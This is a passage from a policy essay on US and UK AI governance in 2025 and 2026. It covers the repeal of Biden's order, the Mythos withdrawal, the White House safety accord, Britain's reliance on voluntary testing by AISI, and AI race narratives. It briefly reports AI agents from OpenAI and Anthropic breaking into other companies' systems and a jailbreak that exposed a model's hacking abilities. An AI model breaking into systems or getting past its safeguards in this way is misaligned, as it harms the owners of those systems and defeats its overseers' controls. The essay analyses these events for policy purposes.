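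| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | – | State laws said to force ideological bias into models | Burdensome state rules | Winning the race | – |

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The order had required the leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) reports in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that Trump called this one of Biden's most "radical practices", which threatened to slow innovation and hand the lead to China. He had campaigned on repealing "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. Biden had issued the order just before the Bletchley summit, so repealing it did not undo anything agreed there.

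A change of government explains this decision well, because Trump also reversed many policies unrelated to AI. Kraus lists agreements and organizations that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term, including the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization. In the first six months of his second term, he disrupted foreign aid, and his administration withdrew most officials from a security conference in Aspen, saying it promoted "the evil of globalism". His administration was therefore unlikely to keep Biden's AI policy, whatever Britain had said about AI.

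Britain bears more responsibility for the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Kamala Harris announced the institute in London during the Bletchley summit, and it shared its name with Britain's. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quotes him as saying that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The British framing may well have helped make "safety" the obvious word for such a body in 2023, but by 2025 Republicans disliked it.

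Observers of American AI policy disagreed about whether the new name mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought it marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and towards speed. The centre's list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view on testing. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Those are the misuse risks Sunak had put first. Carvao has a point about the rest of the centre's work, because Lutnick also told it to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and his examples of risk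 did not include loss of control.

Much of the AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove what officials regarded as obstacles to the industry. The plan said AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas, and it called for removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guide to managing AI risk. Kraus points out that all three subjects appear in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. That makes the G7 a likelier target than Bletchley, and the G7 code had American roots. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the code "built heavily upon" promises that companies made to the Biden White House.

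Just Security noted at the time that some safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations, which suggests that the plan did not dismiss catastrophic risk altogether. The administration was more consistent in opposing binding rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws so that the country "wins the AI race", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

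Kraus thinks Trump was not the only cause of the international retreat from safety, since France changed course before Trump was elected. Kraus also blames lobbying, rivalry with China, growing evidence that AI was profitable, and a Republican belief that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. If anything, Bletchley's narrow agenda should have weakened that belief, but few Republicans seem to have noticed how narrow it was.

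### The reversal of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made the administration reconsider. The White House drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the shelved one.

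*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

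This is similar to the voluntary testing that companies accepted at Bletchley, but it is narrower in subject matter because the test that decides which models are covered measures only cyber capabilities.

Ten days later, it became doubtful whether cooperation was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Officials had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They seem to have been alarmed by a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that could have let unapproved users reach its hacking abilities. Access returned on 1 July.

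On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress concluded that the framework was "voluntary" in name only, and that Trump had gone further than Biden, whose order contained only two main kinds of rule for AI and cloud companies. People on the right agreed that the framework was not really voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

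The US government finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to AISI because it tests American models.

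The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and Transformer could not tell whether officials issued the order of 12 June because they were worried about safety or because they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June executive order as more of Trump's usual government by personal discretion, not a real shift. That is probably right about the method. But a feud with Anthropic cannot explain why the government also held back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

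During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to the worst run of safety failures so far. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the companies also agreed to have auditors check whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

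Those last two promises concern loss of control, the subject that seemed most speculative at Bletchley and that Bouverot had dismissed as science fiction. Trump now put his name to them, and on the same day he told federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that in 2023 mostly the people his advisers called doomers used.

The accord is still only a promise, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee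 meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

### Second thoughts among safety advocates

If safety advocates admitted they had overreached in 2023, that would be stronger evidence than Vance's complaint, but the regrets voiced so far are more limited. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded after the Paris summit that he and others had misjudged how fast politics was moving. The forum post's advice not to open with extinction is about how to talk to the public. Neither is a claim that the British summit was to blame for Trump's decisions.

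After the events of June 2026, Transformer wrote that it was amusing that the government had done something "akin to" what many AI safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long asked for. It still supported government oversight of dangerous models, but called this the worst version of a licensing regime: arbitrary, imposed after release, and based on export laws meant for other purposes. Someone who argued in 2023 that governments should be able to stop a dangerous model might now wish they had said more about courts, published criteria and who would hold the power. This criticism applies to the case for licensing, and Sunak did not argue for licensing.

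### How deep the backlash went

US hostility to AI safety in 2025 combined resistance to binding federal rules, which lasted, with indifference to dangerous capabilities, which did not. In the preamble to the June order, Trump still boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The indifference may never have been general. CAISI had kept its work on cyberattacks and weapons, and Vance had left himself room to change his position.

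The technology changed between Vance's speech and the June order. A model could now find and exploit software flaws well enough to worry the security agencies, and later some models broke into real systems. There is no sign that anyone in Washington had come to think better of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the word "safety" was no more popular with Republicans. If the summit's reputation had been a major influence on American policy, the new evidence of danger should have met more resistance than it did.

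Public opinion also favored caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Trump signed the accord five weeks before congressional elections, so he may have cared more about the voters than about the risk. Neither motive has much to do with how Sunak framed AI policy in 2023.

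The framing may still have delayed the change. An official who already thinks of AI safety as a foreign or left-wing cause may need a bigger shock before acting, and nobody can know how the administration would have responded to a smaller one. The evidence supports at most a modest delay, with Britain as one of several contributors.

### What the lost time cost

More than sixteen months passed between the repeal of Biden's order and Trump's own order. During that time, companies had no federal duty under Biden's order to report their safety tests, although voluntary testing continued. The lost preparation probably mattered more. In August 2025 Kraus warned that leaders who did nothing might find themselves "scrambling to act under intense time pressure", without the institutions or shared trust for an effective response. That is a fair description of June 2026, when the government had no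 published threshold for a dangerous model and no settled procedure for delaying one, and Anthropic's customers lost access for nearly three weeks. By the end of the month, some people in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Keeping Biden's order would have helped only partly. Officials would have seen more test results and had more practice interpreting them, but the order required reporting, so they would still have needed other powers to stop a release. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models under Biden either. A president who kept the order might have used the time to write public criteria, or might have let the reporting become a formality.

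The UK is responsible for little of this delay. Trump had promised voters that he would repeal Biden's order, and the order would have been the same without the Bletchley summit.

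## Did it lead the UK to choose voluntary testing over binding law?

American officials at least had export controls to use when they wanted Mythos 5 withdrawn in June 2026, while British ministers had no law they could use. Three years after Bletchley, no British statute requires a developer to give AISI a model before release, report a dangerous incident or delay a launch, so AISI needs companies' permission to test their models.

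Some critics suspect that voluntary testing is part of the reason the UK has no binding AI law. When MPs ask for legislation, ministers can answer that the government is already testing the models. Ministers also have a reason not to antagonise the companies with a bill, because AISI needs their consent to test. If this is what happened, the focus on catastrophic risk worked against its own aim, because AISI offers little protection against a company that refuses testing.

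Voluntary testing could just as plausibly prepare the way for binding law. A legal duty to test a model does little until someone knows what to measure, how much access a tester needs and which results should stop a release. Before the taskforce, the science department had almost nobody who could have drafted such a duty, let alone enforced it. Voluntary testing provides staff and evidence, and it shows what the companies won't agree to.

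If voluntary testing displaced binding law, we would expect ministers to have been more willing to legislate before AISI existed, and to have cited its work afterwards as a reason for not legislating. If testing instead helped prepare for a law, we would expect proposals for one to draw on AISI's experience, and demand for one to have grown as AISI gained that experience.

### A preference older than the summit

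The white paper of March 2023 set out principles, without legal force, for existing regulators to apply to AI. Ministers expected to legislate later, but only to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which would have put no duty on developers. Sunak did not meet the heads of the AI companies until two months after the white paper. The frontier-safety framing therefore cannot have caused the decision to do without a law on frontier AI.

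The focus on catastrophic risk did supply new justifications for voluntary testing. Sunak argued in October that it was too early to write sensible laws, and an institute that studied the models fitted well with that argument. A government witness later gave MPs a more practical reason. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the witness said that new models would arrive within six months, while passing a law takes about a year on average. "We did not really have a year," the witness said, but ministers had "managed to take tangible action now".

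This is good evidence that testing displaced legislation, because it comes from the government and presents testing as what ministers did instead of passing a law. But the witness was describing a stopgap, and said that "every nation will eventually have to legislate". Speed is a sound reason to start with voluntary testing but a poor reason to still rely on it three years later, which is long enough to pass three laws at the pace the witness described.

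Camrose, the AI minister, told peers that much of the government's effort since the white paper had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Some of that effort might otherwise have gone into a bill, but there is no sign that anyone was planning one for frontier AI. In early 2024, the Lords communications committee complained that the focus on safety was holding the industry back. Tech Monitor reported that the complaint surprised industry observers because they already thought of the government as hands-off.

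By February 2024 ministers were moving towards binding rules. Their response to the consultation on the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has a section on the case for new responsibilities for developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems". Ministers accepted that countries would want binding measures if voluntary ones proved too weak for the risk, though they set no date. The white paper had proposed no such duties eleven months earlier. Attention to frontier AI was much of what had changed since then, so at this stage the focus on catastrophic risk seems to have brought a law closer.

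### Labour's promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. In that month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said they would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but they did not list a bill.

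Ministers repeated the promise in a reply to the Commons science committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said they would shortly publish a consultation, and planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. This was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers and would not necessarily give it power over them.

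Neither the consultation nor the bill appeared in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but were now holding it back to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and that this would take at least another year. The short bill he had put aside would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing.

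The reported reasons concerned Washington and copyright, not AISI. Labour ministers also planned a bill to make testing compulsory, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought voluntary testing was enough.

The King's Speech of May 2026 brought no frontier AI bill either. In a Lords debate on 4 June, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer blamed "regulatory squeamishness", saying that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. The peer added that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity while hesitating over AI safety. Another speaker in the debate, from the party that had set up AISI, opposed a single AI regulator and then praised AISI as "the thing that we are doing well". Those remarks would fit the view that testing had become an excuse not to legislate, but the speaker's main concern was to protect growth and innovation.

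Ministers make the same connection. One minister, pressed by an MP about regulation in the Commons, listed existing rules on the use of algorithms, new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and then AISI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that AISI's tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The claim that AISI makes a law unnecessary is common enough that Ritchie rebuts it in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie argues that AISI exists to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them, which is not the same as protecting people from them.

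Ministers can cite AISI when defending the lack of a binding law, but that is weak evidence that AISI influenced their decision. A minister who had decided against a bill for the sake of growth would cite it too.

A change of prime minister probably caused more delay. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026 and, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet but works across the Cabinet Office and a new business department.

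### What the companies promised and what they delivered

The companies agreed at Bletchley to support testing before release, but the published summary set no minimum testing period and no penalty for skipping the tests.

Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let AISI test a model before release. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee said it was "concerned" and that this, if true, would undermine the institute's work.

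Access later improved. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The paper also warns that AISI's approach, which relies on the companies' goodwill, is under threat.

Some of that goodwill ran out in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the decision to wider concern about openness in the industry. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either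 company.

The companies may not have had a free choice. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, said at a hearing with Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models "in recent weeks", according to UK Parliament. If American officials also caused the September refusals, a British statute would have helped only a little, since it could not overrule American export law. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but British customers would then have to wait until the United States allowed the testing.

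Testing has continued all the same. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, said in a written answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He did not say whether it tests all of them.

Parliament has run into the same limits. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, and Anthropic blacked out parts of the published report. Byrne asked for the full text. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British business, refused on 4 December because the missing passages could help other developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and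 Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that her reasoning strengthened the concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic did not have to let METR in, so it had been fairly open by industry standards, but MPs still could not see the blacked-out evidence.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. She also raised the case of Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and later an AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related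 to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's two roles make it harder for outsiders to tell whether ministers avoid binding rules on principle or to keep on good terms with their partners, though they do not show that anyone softened a policy to please Anthropic.

### The business committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for a law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and attributed it to voluntary cooperation and the talent the institute had attracted. But they concluded that cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, that it would hear about incidents, or that any action would follow when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

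The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table shows what voluntary testing could do about each one, a comparison the committee did not make.

| Gap | Could testing by consent fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | No, though results could inform one |
| No statutory power to get access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, where AISI has access |
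| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Only if a company invites testers in |
| No proof of safety before release | Partly |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights | No, testers can only warn |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
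| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

Testing partly fills two or three of the ten gaps, so a minister who cites AISI in reply to a demand for legislation leaves most of that demand unanswered.

The committee thought no single remedy would be enough. It proposed targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Some of these would help a person refused a loan by a faulty algorithm and others address losing control of a frontier model, so the committee evidently did not think it had to choose between the two kinds of risk.

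They wanted to keep testing and regulation apart. They wrote that decisions about which risks to accept belong with a government that answers to Parliament. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had already argued for this separation. It recommended a narrow bill on frontier safety that would build on companies' existing promises, and warned that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. ControlAI wants the opposite, with AISI itself enforcing safety standards. Companies would probably tell a regulator less than they now tell AISI. But they might also tell AISI less once a separate regulator could act on its findings, so the separation might not protect AISI's relationship with companies as well as its supporters hope.

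The committee's report supports the idea that testing prepares the way for law. The committee treated AISI as the source of expertise for a future law, and it could describe the weaknesses of voluntary access because AISI had relied on it for three years. Without that record, the argument for statutory powers would have been largely theoretical.

### The call to ban superintelligence

Other parliamentarians wanted to go much further. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of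 the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without ministers' support.

Narayan then said at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer at the firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but the law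 does not ban training. Narayan's argument also did not address models built abroad and used in Britain.

Narayan needed a reason not to legislate and found one in copyright law, without relying on AISI. Ministers would probably have found reasons not to legislate even if AISI had never existed.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its own report six days after he introduced his bill. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee called for a new law and an oversight body with enforcement powers that would cover the whole AI supply chain. Within a week, Sobel had asked for protection from both superintelligence and biased algorithms. In Parliament, at least, fear of catastrophe was adding to the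 pressure for binding rules.

### What Burnham's government has said about a law

Narayan (2026) was more guarded in a letter to Byrne on 23 September, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. He had just received a letter from AISI warning that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee them. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles: control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne pointed out that these principles echoed his own committee's report.

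The committee had asked for statutory powers, but Burnham proposed an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that he wants the G20 to adopt. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours. As his office described it, the bill puts duties mainly on the possible victims of an attack, such as energy and water suppliers, and on data centres and IT providers. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, but no bill on frontier AI. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers now intend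 to seek common standards through the G20 first and introduce dedicated British legislation afterwards.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained on 6 December why the UK had rejected a new law to slow frontier AI. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He added that American companies develop the most advanced models first and Chinese companies follow after a delay, so no country could solve the problem with its own law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from Burnham and from MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

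When Reynolds gave access to models as a reason not to legislate, he was talking about Britain's access in general, which would include the businesses, hospitals and security agencies that want to use them. His remark therefore supports the critics' suspicion less than it first appears to. Britain's dependence comes from where the companies are, so a minister could have given the same reason even if Sunak had never held a summit. AISI's need for early access adds to the problem, though probably not by much.

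Reynolds's argument is fair against a law that slows development, because a single medium-sized market cannot enforce such a law on companies abroad. The argument is much less persuasive against smaller duties. A company is unlikely to stop serving British customers because it has to report serious incidents within a few days or protect employees who raise concerns.

The government may also be less opposed to legal powers than Reynolds sounded. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had tabled a clause for the cyber security bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she read the clause correctly, ministers are seeking something close to compulsory testing. Burnham's office did not mention any such power when it described the bill five weeks later,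 so it is too early to call this a change of policy.

### Whether Britain would have legislated sooner without the framing

By comparison, the European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model and impose fines. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later. On paper, the Act covers several of the gaps Byrne's committee found in Britain.

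The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley, and few companies can afford to leave the EU market. Britain had no comparable bill in early 2023 for AISI to displace. Negotiators in Brussels added the duties for the riskiest models during 2023, amid the same alarm that moved Sunak. That alarm strengthened a European law that was already under way, whereas the British government had just decided not to have one.

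South Korea is a better case for judging whether a testing institute hinders legislation. It hosted the summit after Bletchley, opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024 and passed a general law on AI the following month, so a government can evidently do all three. Korea's law is broader and less strict than the one Byrne's committee wants, so the comparison is far from exact.

The bill that Labour promised was a frontier-safety bill. It was to apply only to companies with the most powerful models, and would mainly require them to submit those models to the body that Sunak had created. Without the framing of 2023, Labour might still have promised something on AI, but it would have been less likely to promise this bill. So the framing helped to produce the bill that people now blame it for delaying.

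A broader summit in 2023 might have led to a broader bill, with unions and rights groups campaigning for it. That could have helped, since Labour ministers listen to unions. But broadening the bill also delayed it in 2025, when Kyle added copyright. Ministers had expected to introduce only one broad measure, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, and that has not become law either. AISI's tests of frontier models were no substitute for that duty, which concerned how regulators handle AI in areas such as hiring and lending. A general reluctance to legislate is a simpler explanation for both failures than the early focus on catastrophic risk.

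The framing may have done some harm in the second half of 2024. Labour had a large majority and had promised legislation, and Biden was still president, so a short bill would have met little resistance from Washington. AISI's existence may have made a bill seem less urgent to ministers busy with a new government. No document or testimony shows this, and the reported reasons for the later delays are different, so it would be unfair to blame the framing for more than a small part of the lost time.

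The UK did lose something by not passing the short bill. If Parliament had passed it as the Guardian described it, Anthropic would probably have had to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it in Britain.

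## Did it sharpen competition between states?

Jonathan Reynolds warned that a British law might cause the country to lose access to frontier models. He was describing governments that treat AI as a source of national power, and one criticism of the 2023 focus on catastrophic risk is that it helped lead them to do so.

The UK's early focus on catastrophic risk could have sharpened competition between states in three ways. Officials who hear that AI may be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may conclude that it is also powerful enough to win a war, and hurry to get it before a rival does. Governments may compete for the prestige of hosting summits and institutes. Security services may also take over AI safety work and share what they learn only with allies, even though every country faces the danger.

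### The race before Bletchley

Talk of an AI race was common long before Sunak took an interest. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 conference paper by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, noted that people increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage, and that this language partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitious national goals. The paper warned that either talk of a race or a real one might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a 2019 review of ethical guidelines, concluded that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself".

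Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017. The table lists the main events since then, including the summit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China publishes a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2017 | Sam Altman tells US intelligence officials that China has started an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
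| 2021 | A US national security commission on AI calls for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | The Bletchley summit takes place, and China signs the Declaration |
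| January–February 2025 | American companies, France and the EU announce very large investments in AI |
| July 2025 | The US AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance |

Britain's framing cannot have caused the chip controls, the most important measure any state has taken in this competition, because they came about thirteen months before the Bletchley summit.

Worry about very powerful AI may still have contributed. Transformer, citing a Wired report, traces the key work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT, Washington policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting "decisive strategic advantage". The strategy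 that followed was to slow China down by denying it chips.

Transformer's article is good evidence that people who fear catastrophe can end up promoting a race. The evidence is stronger because the article names Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as a backer of the organisations that shaped this thinking. But the ideas came from American officials, think tanks and AI companies, and the article never mentions Bletchley.

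### From dangerous to decisive

A warning about catastrophe can push a government in either direction. Suppose that racing raises its chance of being first by p, that being first rather than second is worth G, and that the haste adds a probability r of a disaster costing C. Then racing is worthwhile only if

p × G > r × C.

With invented values of 0.2 for p, 100 for G and 1,000 for C, a government should race only if it thinks r, the added risk of disaster, is below 2%. Warnings like Sunak's raise estimates of r and C, so on their own they are reasons to slow down. They sharpen competition only if listeners also raise their estimate of G because they assume that anything so dangerous must be worth having first.

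Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If they hold, racing would raise the risks of a war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of damage to liberal democracy. An official who accepted the whole argument would not race, but one who accepted the part about military advantage and discounted the dangers might.

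The Bletchley Declaration describes harms that could cross any border, does not discuss military advantage, and promises cooperation. Some governments could still have concluded that they should compete. Evidence of this would be an official citing the British warnings when asking for money, or a burst of AI activity in the countries that followed those warnings most closely.

China is a useful test because its government attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration. If the summit had convinced Beijing that AI was a decisive weapon, its later plans should show some urgency about AGI, but Transformer found little. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The country's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year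 plan published in March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI. Still, nothing in this record suggests that the summit led Beijing to join a race for AGI.

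Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing in a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the supposed contest between the US and China to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He argued that the stronger versions of this story are promoted almost only in the West, and that many of the people promoting them stand to gain from investments or looser rules. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, also found numerous ways to challenge the comparison with the Cold War. "Fiction" may be too strong for a rivalry in which one side has spent years restricting the other's supply of chips. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is right to warn that China may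 feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, whether or not it is racing now.

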